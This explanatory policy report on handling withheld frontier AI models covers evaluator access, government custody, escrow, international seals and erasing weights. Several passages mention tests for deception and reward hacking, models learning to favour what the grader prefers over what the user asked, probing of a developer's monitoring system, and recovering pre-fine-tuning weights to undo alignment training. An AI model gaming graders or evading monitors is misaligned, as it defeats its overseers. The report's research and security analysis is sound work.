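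OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for them to work on site in a secure environment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the intended task).

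Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which quotes her, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

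Even short visits can be productive. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

All of this research depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and even governments have no guaranteed access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before.

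The companies also designed these programmes around models in active use. An embedded team can't study a sealed model until the key holders open it. The team could still help at that point by checking the package's digest, running the approved tests and watching staff wipe the machine afterwards.

### Does the research need the withheld model?

Supporters of continued access argue that a weaker model can't replace the withheld one in safety research because it lacks the property that caused the pause. This is clearly true when the pause was caused by a model crossing a capability threshold. Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's Critical rating, which the company confirmed on 1 September, and a filter that stops an earlier model's attacks may miss Astra's. Researchers also need the withheld model to test any fix for it. Custodians of the last smallpox stocks have made a similar case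 for keeping the virus for research.

One objection is that researchers can do most of this work on other models. They can develop probes, filters and training methods on public models, which need no protection from theft. In August, while its largest training run was on hold, OpenAI relied on smaller runs to gather evidence about alignment. Weaker models may also show milder forms of a bad tendency. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. Researchers could study that trend in early checkpoints, but they would need the final model to see how far it went.

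Another objection is that any access makes the model less secure, however good the reason. If each research session carried a 1% risk of theft, there would be a 63% chance of somebody copying the weights over 100 sessions. If an enclave reduced the risk per session to 0.1%, the chance over 100 sessions would still be nearly 10%. The key holders may also become less careful with repetition, and may barely read a request after approving 50 others.

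Both objections are strong arguments against opening the model routinely, but not against ever opening it. Researchers could develop their methods on weaker models and save the withheld one for questions they can't answer without it. Five sessions with a 0.1% risk each carry a total risk of about 0.5%, which may be worth accepting to learn whether a fix works. This plan suits a pause of years better than one of weeks. In a short pause, researchers may need the model almost every day, which would make a hardened environment more practical than a seal.

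## Handing the weights to a government or an international body

Outside evaluators can study a withheld model only as long as its developer agrees. A government can overrule the developer, and it can take control of a model in three different ways.

| Arrangement | What the government can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The government orders the developer not to use the model | Punish disobedience | Run the model in secret |
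| The government holds a copy | Run the model whenever it likes | Everything it could do before |
| The government holds the only copy | Run the model, or refuse to let anyone run it | Train an equivalent model |

These have different effects on theft. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance per year of getting the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of getting them from a government vault. An order by itself leaves the risk at 2%. If the government takes a copy and the developer keeps its own, the risk goes up to

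$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.030,$$

or 3%. It falls to 1% only if the government holds the only copy. The United States has issued an order and has taken a copy, but no government appears to have taken the only copy of a frontier model.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

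Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, without first writing a general rule. US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if nobody leaves California, which would explain why the order reached Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export control powers of its kind. (The Biden administration had published a rule in January 2025 requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.)

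On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a transfer of weights. Under the order, Anthropic's American employees could have kept using both models. The order cut off public access to the models for 19 days, but anyone able to break into Anthropic's servers could still have stolen the weights.

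Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the process because the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought other public models could do what the demonstration showed. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department could undo its order with a notice. Weak evidence would matter much more if the government seized the weights, because a developer that got them back couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

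### The copy at Los Alamos

In May 2025, OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3, then one of the company's best models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. By August, Venado was on a classified network and serving researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, according to an announcement by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the laboratories.

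OpenAI kept selling access to o3 after the delivery, so the government's copy was not the only one. The arrangement was voluntary. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had announced it in January, about four months before the delivery, and said that the three laboratories would share Venado.

The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos shows that a developer can move a frontier model by hand and that a government can run it on a closed network. It is weaker evidence about custody of a withheld model, because the laboratory wanted to use the model. Demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox.

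### Legal grounds for taking the weights

The simplest legal basis for custody is the developer's consent, and a developer that wants safer storage could sign a contract within weeks. Taking the weights against the developer's wishes would be harder for a government, and the main US legal powers are poorly suited to it.

| Law | What it allows | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive the weights | The developer keeps the weights |
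| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies put government orders first, and allocate materials and services for national defence | Courts have not settled whether it covers taking a model in order to leave it unused |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings in property with a foreign interest during a declared emergency | It allows confiscation only in connection with hostilities or an attack, and only of foreign property |
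| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Keep the contents of a patent application secret | Weights are not a patent application |

A president who acts without clear authority from Congress may lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

Even a lawful seizure could be expensive. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Weights would probably qualify, but they would be hard to value. The developer would ask for the revenue it expected, and the government would argue that the model was too dangerous to sell and so would have earned nothing.

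Congress could write a custody law, but the measures now under discussion mostly concern testing and permission to deploy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act would make review by the NSA compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. These proposals would provide a better process for using the power that Commerce used in June, but blocking a model still leaves the weights with the developer.

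### Escrow

Escrow is a way to move the weights without seizing them. A small software supplier whose customers depend on its product will often deposit the source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

Under a contract for a withheld model, the agent would instead keep the weights from the developer until, for example, a named review board had approved the safeguards. The developer would still own the weights, which would avoid the question of compensation, and the agent would have no product to launch.

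The parties to a contract can usually change it. If the developer and the government both want the model back, the agent holding the weights has no grounds to refuse, so the contract should give someone else a veto over amendments. It should also cover the developer's bankruptcy, since the weights may be the most valuable thing its creditors can sell. The agent, like any vault operator, should hold the tapes without the key.

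### How a handover would work

The developer would prepare the weights as it would for its own cold store. Couriers would take the encrypted tapes to the custodian, who would check them against the published digest. The developer would then delete its own copies, though outsiders couldn't easily confirm that it had.

Government storage creates complications that a private vault doesn't. Under the US rules for classified information, officials can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. A developer's weights could therefore become classified at about the time the government takes custody of them, while any copy left at the company would still be an ordinary commercial file. Security clearances normally require US citizenship and often take months, so the engineers who know how to load the model might not be allowed into the room where it is kept. The weights need to come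 with instructions that people unfamiliar with the model can follow.

Both sides also have to settle in advance how custody ends. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days for a review, extendable by another 30, and lets the developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. That rule is reasonable for routine testing, because an understaffed agency shouldn't be able to ban a product by ignoring it. Applied to a model in custody, it would have the same weakness as a time-lock, which opens even if the danger hasn't passed. Without a deadline, the government could keep the model for years because nobody made a decision.

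One compromise is to require a written decision by a fixed date, with reasons a court can review, and to keep the model sealed until then. When the custodian returns the weights, it should also have to account for any altered versions it made.

### Are governments better at keeping secrets?

Governments have some advantages over a company in guarding the weights. Their intelligence services may learn through spying that a foreign state is planning a theft. Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can, and they already have guarded buildings disconnected from outside networks. At Los Alamos, a Vox reporter saw what was effectively cold storage, shelves of magnetic tape holding nuclear data too sensitive to put on an accessible network.

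Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from US companies, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. He offers no evidence of a particular theft, but developers don't claim they can stop a determined state.

The government's own record is mixed, even without the theft from the CIA's isolated network in 2016.

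| When | Holder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Los Alamos | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with clearance, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb |
| 2000 | Los Alamos | Two hard drives of nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier |
| 2013 | NSA | Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a large collection of classified files and gave them to journalists |
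| 2015 | Office of Personnel Management | The agency disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people |
| 2016–2017 | NSA | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools |

The missing hard drives are the closest match to a model stored on tape, since they were small, portable and supposed to be in a locked vault. Later, in 2004, Los Alamos stopped most of its work over two missing disks, but investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Somebody had made barcodes for them and entered them in the inventory. A custodian with such inaccurate records couldn't tell whether a tape had been stolen.

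These cases don't show how often governments fail to protect secrets, because governments hold an enormous number of them and rarely publicise the thefts they prevent. Companies have had many breaches too. The cases do show that the type of facility matters more than who owns it. The personnel records were on ordinary office networks, which nobody is proposing for a withheld model. Fuchs and Snowden were insiders with security clearances, so vetting reduces the risk of insider theft but doesn't remove it.

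The weights are probably safer in a classified vault than on a developer's production servers, but much of that gain comes from taking them offline, which the developer could do itself. The government adds armed guards, counter-intelligence and tougher vetting, which matter most if the likely thief is another state.

### What the custodian might do with the model

Storing the weights in a government vault removes the commercial pressure to release the model, because the government loses no revenue or customers to competitors while it keeps them stored. But governments face other pressures, which are strongest during a war or an international crisis.

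An intelligence service would be most tempted to use a model withheld for its hacking skill. The NSA faced a smaller temptation with a single flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it reportedly exploited for more than five years before telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but the NSA had lost control of its tool for exploiting the flaw, and the Shadow Brokers published it in April. In May, criminals used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that spread to some 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. A model that can find many such flaws would be much more tempting to use.

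The best defence is to give the government the tapes of encrypted weights without the decryption key. If universities, companies and other states hold enough of the key shares, officials can guard the model but can't run it on their own authority. This gives up very little, since officials don't need to decrypt the weights to guard them.

Critics also object that storing every model at one site would create a very attractive target. Suppose five developers each have a withheld model, and any site has a 1% chance per year of a successful theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4.9% with five separate sites and 1% with one shared site, but a thief at the shared site gets all five models. If one stolen model does nearly as much harm as five, the shared site is better unless holding all five attracts enough extra effort to push its risk above roughly 5%, which is plausible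 for a state attacker.

Custody may make foreign governments and customers trust the models less. The June order cut off every foreign user with no notice, and custody would give officials more permanent control. The rules are also hard to inspect, because the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) says it is unclear whether developers may still share models with other governments. A rival state could reasonably suspect that a model taken for safekeeping had gone to the military.

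A developer that hands over the weights still has its staff, data and code, so it can train a replacement unless the government also restricts training.

### The proposed role of CAISSI

Holding weights is not currently a listed duty of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models and may seem the natural US custodian. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and help with voluntary standards.

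The centre would also need far more money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Guarding two vaults, at the earlier estimate of $876,000 a year, would take nearly 9% of the allocation, not including the cost of computers.

Its independence is in doubt as well. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Being closer to the president would be a poor position for a custodian, whose main task is to refuse people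 who want the model opened, although some observers think it could bring the centre more funding.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, "CAISI+", with its own high-security computing facilities. These would suit testing dangerous models, and the centre might eventually be able to store them too. For now, it makes more sense to separate testing from storage. A national laboratory that already guards classified material could keep the tapes, and CAISI could check the digest, hold a key share and run the approved tests when the holders open the model.

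### Custody shared between rival states

If one government holds a dangerous model, its rivals have a reason to steal it or build their own. Joint custody is meant to reassure them that nobody is using the model.

The most detailed proposal for an international halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), deals mainly with future models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. People would keep access to current applications that are safe, so existing models would mostly stay in use.

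That scheme is poorly suited to a finished model that is too dangerous to run, because inspectors who might find the chips needed to train a frontier model could not expect to find the few needed to run one. The proposal requires states to declare clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A state could therefore run a hidden copy on a cluster it doesn't have to declare, so an agreement of this kind would need separate rules for existing weights.

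The two governments are far from that. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both are for communication, and neither government appears to have announced anything about holding weights. On 1 December, Wiblin was still discussing an AI treaty with China as something the United States might one day want.

If the two governments did agree, they could store the encrypted tapes in a third country and split the key so that neither could open them alone. The developer's home state would probably refuse, because the host could seize the tapes and a rival could block access to an American model. It would be easier to leave the tapes where they are, under foreign seals and cameras. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already use both to detect whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits.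 Neither side would have to hand anything over, and each could check that the container was still shut. The seals would not help inspectors find copies kept elsewhere, which is the hardest part of any such agreement.

### The nuclear fuel bank

The IAEA also keeps its own reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for reactors in Kazakhstan, about enough to load one large reactor. It does so because a country that fears losing its fuel supplier may decide to build an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs.

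The IAEA owns the uranium in the reserve. Kazakhstan provides the site and is responsible for guarding the uranium, under an agreement that protects the agency's property from Kazakhstan's courts. A country can buy from the reserve only if it can't get fuel on the market, has accepted IAEA inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities, and has no unresolved questions about diverting nuclear material. The agency's director general applies these criteria, so a country doesn't need a rival government's permission to buy.

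Much of this would carry over to weights. The owner and the guard are different bodies, the conditions for release were written before anyone needed them, and the host can't lawfully help itself. (The World Health Organization's oversight of the last smallpox stocks is another precedent, and a closer one in that the aim is to keep something dangerous out of use.)

The fuel bank took about nine years to set up. The IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, the building opened in 2017, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. Voluntary contributions of about $150 million paid for it. A pause may end long before nine years have passed, so an international store for weights would have to be set up before the model it was meant to hold was built.

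Uranium is also much easier to keep track of than model weights. Inspectors can weigh a cylinder of uranium, and if it is still in the building, nobody else has it. Finding a tape of the weights in its sealed container doesn't rule out other copies, because somebody could have copied it years earlier.

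## Erasing every copy, and what survives erasure

A deleted model needs no vault, key holders or custodian, but there may be other copies that nobody remembers. An inspector looking at a sealed tape has the same difficulty. The developer also has to deal with *residual artifacts*, the things besides the final weights that make a deleted model easier to rebuild, from old checkpoints to what the staff remember.

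### Where the copies are

Meta reports that at full scale it trained Llama 3, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 chips. Each group of 128 chips held one copy of the model, so the cluster had 128 copies in memory at once. Those copies are the easy ones to erase, because this kind of memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

The lasting copies exist because hardware fails. Over 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. A run that stops has to restart from its last checkpoint, so developers save checkpoints often. A training checkpoint is much larger than the finished model, because it also contains the *optimiser state*, the extra numbers that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. In a common arrangement the two together take 14 bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that makes

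$$10^{12} \times 14 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ terabytes}$$

per checkpoint, and a developer that keeps 100 of them has 1,400 terabytes to erase.

A developer can start with the inventory it draws up before putting a model into cold storage, but erasing every copy requires a more complete one. Servers that run a model usually keep the weights on a local drive so that they can restart quickly. A program that crashes may write the contents of its memory to disk for engineers to examine. Storage systems also duplicate data automatically, and those duplicates don't appear in any list of files.

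### Overwriting

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July draft of the US government's guidance on erasing data, distinguishes three levels of erasure. *Clearing* a device protects against someone who plugs it in and looks. *Purging* makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, and may leave the device reusable. *Destroying* gives the same protection but leaves the device useless for storage. Clearing isn't enough for model weights, because a state that wanted them would have such a laboratory.

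The usual way to clear a device is to overwrite it with other data. This works well on magnetic hard disks, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting many times, which adds very little.

Solid-state drives can't overwrite data in place. Flash memory has to erase a large block before it can write to any part of it again, so the drive writes new data elsewhere and marks the old copy as stale. The stale copy stays on the chips until the drive reuses the space. It is inaccessible through the computer, but someone who takes the drive apart can read it from the chips. Wei, Grupp and colleagues did this in 2011 with equipment that cost $1,000 to build, and found as many as 16 stale copies of some files (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*).

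They then tried the standard ways of erasing a drive. Every method of overwriting a single file failed, and the worst result left about three-quarters of the contents behind. Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, though one drive still held about 1% of its data after 20 passes. Many drives have a built-in erase command. Of the seven drives that reported supporting it and could be checked, only four carried it out reliably, and one reported success even though all its data was intact.

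Those drives are old, and newer ones may do better, but the cause of the problem hasn't changed. Weights also usually share a drive with other files, and overwriting did worst in that situation. It's safer to wipe the whole drive. A thief who recovers three-quarters of the weights doesn't have a working model, but the experiments by Martic and colleagues on split models suggest that repairing the model could take much less training than starting again.

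### Clouds and backups

A developer that rents storage can't take the drives apart, and usually doesn't know which ones hold its data. *Data deletion on Google Cloud*, last updated in May 2024, describes what happens after a customer asks for deletion. Google may first keep the data for up to 30 days in case the request was a mistake. Removing it from active systems generally takes about two months from the request. Deleting it from backups takes longer, because they combine many customers' data in large snapshots that Google keeps for a fixed time. Google commits to finishing within about 180 days, so a developer that deletes a model on 1 January may have to wait until the end of June for the last backup to expire.

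In its Cloud Storage service, Google also destroys the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable well before the backups expire. Chandramouli and Hibbard think destroying the keys may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage.

### Destroying the key

*Cryptographic erasure* means destroying the key to encrypted data and leaving the data where it is. The developer has to erase only 32 bytes instead of terabytes, which typically takes a fraction of a second. Unlike the other methods, it also works on copies that the developer can't reach, including encrypted tapes that a thief has already taken.

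Erasing the encryption key does nothing to a copy saved without encryption. Chandramouli and Hibbard rule out the method if sensitive data was on the device before encryption was switched on, or if nobody knows whether it was. This condition is hard to meet for a model, because any program that writes unencrypted weights to disk during training creates a copy that stays readable after the key is gone. The developer therefore has to encrypt from the first checkpoint onwards, not just from the day it decides to withhold the model. It also makes sense to use a separate key for each model, so that the developer can erase one without losing others on the same drives.

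Copies of the key are the other weakness. If keys have been backed up or escrowed, Chandramouli and Hibbard would trust the method only if the owner is highly confident about where those keys went. The final version of the guidance, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable and refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the details of most other techniques.

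If a key is split 3-of-5, at least three holders have to destroy their shares, including any old ones they kept from before a refresh. A long time-lock kept as insurance against lost shares would defeat the erasure, because it contains another copy of the key.

Some drives encrypt all their data and store the key internally. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can confirm that such a drive has destroyed its key, even by dismantling it. Because they had found bugs in erase commands, they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that it had. A careful developer would destroy the key first, to protect the data while the drive is taken to the incinerator, and then destroy the drive.

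### Physical destruction

Even destroying a drive is less straightforward than it sounds. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend against shredding or pulverising storage media for anything but the least sensitive data, and they note that some techniques become ineffective as storage gets denser. Modern flash chips hold roughly 20 gigabits per square millimetre. A fragment 2 millimetres across could therefore hold

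$$4 \times 20 = 80 \text{ gigabits},$$

or 10 gigabytes, which is 1% of a one-terabyte model. Reading such a fragment would be extremely difficult, and 1% of a model is nearly worthless on its own. But the fragment could also contain the whole encryption key, so media that have held keys should be burned or melted.

Magnets erase tape only if they are strong enough for that type of tape. They don't erase flash memory, which doesn't store data magnetically. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a machine that thoroughly erases hard disks, and all the data survived.

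### What a rebuilder could start from

Even if the developer erases every copy of the final weights, other items could help someone rebuild the model. The table lists them in rough order of how much of the training each one saves. Nobody appears to have measured them all on one scale, so the order is partly a judgement.

| Artifact | What it saves | Where a custodian should look |
|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints and fine-tuned variants | Nearly all of the training | Training storage, researchers' folders, fine-tuning services |
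| Base model (the result of pre-training) | From about half to 95% of the computing | Shared storage, often as the parent of other products |
| Optimiser state | Little alone, but the file may contain the weights | Beside each checkpoint |
| Distilled models | Much of the ability, usually in a smaller model | Cheaper products, and small helper models that speed up a large one |
| Logged outputs | The work of producing examples to train on | Customer logs, test records, reinforcement learning records |
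| Reinforcement learning environments and graders | Months of staff work | Code stores, outside suppliers |
| Data mixture | The trials needed to choose the data | Data pipelines and their settings |
| Code and hyperparameters (training settings) | Failed runs and tuning | Code stores, experiment trackers |
| Staff knowledge | Time and mistakes | Current and former employees |

Several of these are more useful together. Someone with the base model, the environments and the code only has to repeat the last stage of training.

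### Leftover weights

A fine-tuned variant is already a working model, and it may be as dangerous as the original. A developer might think it could delete the original and safely keep a variant that behaves less harmfully, such as one trained to refuse harmful requests.

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this can be a mistake. They studied *LoRA*, a cheap way of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. A model's weights form large grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, but a typical LoRA change to it can be written with about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. If *W* is the original grid and *Mᵢ* is the change made for variant *i*, then the variant contains

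$$W'_i = W + M_i.$$

*W* can't be identified from one variant, but it can be recovered from several variants of the same model, because they all contain the same *W* and each differs from it only in this very limited way. The method needs no training data and doesn't require running the model. For Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics chips. In one example, they undid the training that had aligned the model with human preferences.

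The method only works on LoRA variants, and it needs more than one. Fine-tuning that changes all the weights freely doesn't leave the pattern the method relies on. At the time, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family with several versions aligned using LoRA. A custodian who deletes a model also has to delete its LoRA variants, however harmless each one looks.

Other methods repair a variant's abilities without recovering the original weights. Fine-tuning a model for one subject often makes it worse at others. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a small add-on network that brought fine-tuned models back to 93.4% of their base models' average score on general tests. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their score in the new subject. The 93.4% figure includes abilities the models had never lost, so it overstates the repair's effect. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) achieves a similar repair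 without training by filtering the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. This method needs the base model for comparison, so destroying the base model would make it unusable.

Some kinds of damage are harder to undo. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) tried simple corrections to the final predictions of 14 fine-tuned or further-trained models, without changing their weights. The corrections recovered at most 36% of the models' lost performance at predicting ordinary web text. Even that figure may overstate how well the method works, since it also recovered 29% in a simulation where the damage was purely random. But a thief who has the variant's weights can also train it further.

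How much computing the base model saves depends on how the developer divided the work between pre-training and later training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the base model for R1 and about 147,000 more to turn it into R1, so anyone with the base model already had 95% of the computing done. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing as pre-training. At that ratio, the base model would save about half the computing.

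The optimiser state is easy to overlook. It mainly helps a training run resume smoothly from a checkpoint, but many training programs work with a compact copy of the weights and store a more precise copy in the same file as the optimiser state. A developer that deletes the compact copy but keeps that file still has the model's weights.

### Distilled models and logged outputs

Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a rebuilder can try it without the weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller public models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, scored 47%.

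Much smaller collections can help too. A group led by researchers at Stanford substantially improved a public model's mathematics with 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. But the public model was already capable, and the examples probably drew out existing ability rather than adding much. An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style far better than its knowledge. Distillation seems to work best for teaching a particular skill to a model that is already strong. These results are weaker evidence that anyone could recover a whole frontier model this way.

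Rivals apparently find distillation worth the effort. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported the same month that a campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. The accusers are competitors who also want tighter controls on Chinese firms, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the collectors gained.

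Sixteen million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would take up about 64 gigabytes as text, far less than the weights of a frontier model. No custodian can recall text that outsiders have already collected. A model withheld before release has had few users, so outsiders will have collected little, but its developer may have a great deal. If the developer saves the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks along with the grader's scores, it has a very large set of answers with the good ones marked, which is better material for training another model than customers' conversations.

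### Environments, data, code and people

The remaining artifacts don't contain the model's ability, but they make it cheaper to produce again.

An *environment* is a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a simulated office computer or a collection of software bugs to fix. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year, which suggests that good ones are hard to make. If a model is withheld for its hacking skill, the environments used to train that skill may be almost as sensitive as the weights, because a developer could use them to teach another model the same skill.

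DataComp-LM, a 2024 project to compare ways of selecting training text, shows the value of a good data mixture. With better filtering, its 7-billion-weight model beat the previous best model trained on open data by 6.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test, with 40% less computing. Good settings are worth less but still save some computing. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI found better settings for a 6.7-billion-weight model by tuning a small one, and the search took about 7% as much computing as the full training run.

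Nobody can delete what the staff know, but that knowledge fades. In the 2000s, the US government needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for refurbished nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. The result was $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year, according to the Government Accountability Office. AI developers would probably lose less knowledge over a short pause, because their staff would still be building similar models.

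### How the FTC defines the scope of deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had to decide several times how much a company must delete. It has sometimes required companies that trained a model on improperly obtained data to destroy the model as well as the data.

| Company | Year | What it had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Algorithms or equations that came wholly or partly from Facebook users' data |
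| Everalbum | 2021 | Models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Models and algorithms developed with data from children using its Kurbo app |
| Ring | 2023 | Models and algorithms derived from customers' videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Models and algorithms derived from its facial recognition images |

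According to the FTC, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition without proper consent and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's order gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and required a sworn statement that it had done so. Whether such a statement about a frontier model would be credible is a separate question. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to tell outside companies to delete what they had received, which is a useful precedent for a model with copies at cloud providers and evaluators.

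The FTC's orders cover the data and whatever the company made with it. An order to delete a withheld model would have to cover the fine-tuned variants, distilled models and logged outputs made from it, as well as the earlier checkpoints and base model it came from. The FTC's wording wouldn't clearly cover environments, graders or training code, because nobody made those from the model.

The phrase "in whole or in part" would also go too far if a regulator copied it unchanged. Developers now use their models to write code and produce training data for the next ones. Read literally, an order with that wording might require a developer to destroy the withheld model's successors, including some already on sale. A workable order would need a cut-off, such as covering only models trained directly on the withheld model's outputs.

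### How much to delete

A developer that deletes only the final weights can recreate them from an earlier checkpoint with little retraining. If the last surviving checkpoint was saved one day before a 100-day run ended, the developer has to repeat only 1% of the training. A thief can use the same checkpoint, and may find it easier to steal than the final weights, because people tend to stop guarding a model once they believe it is gone.

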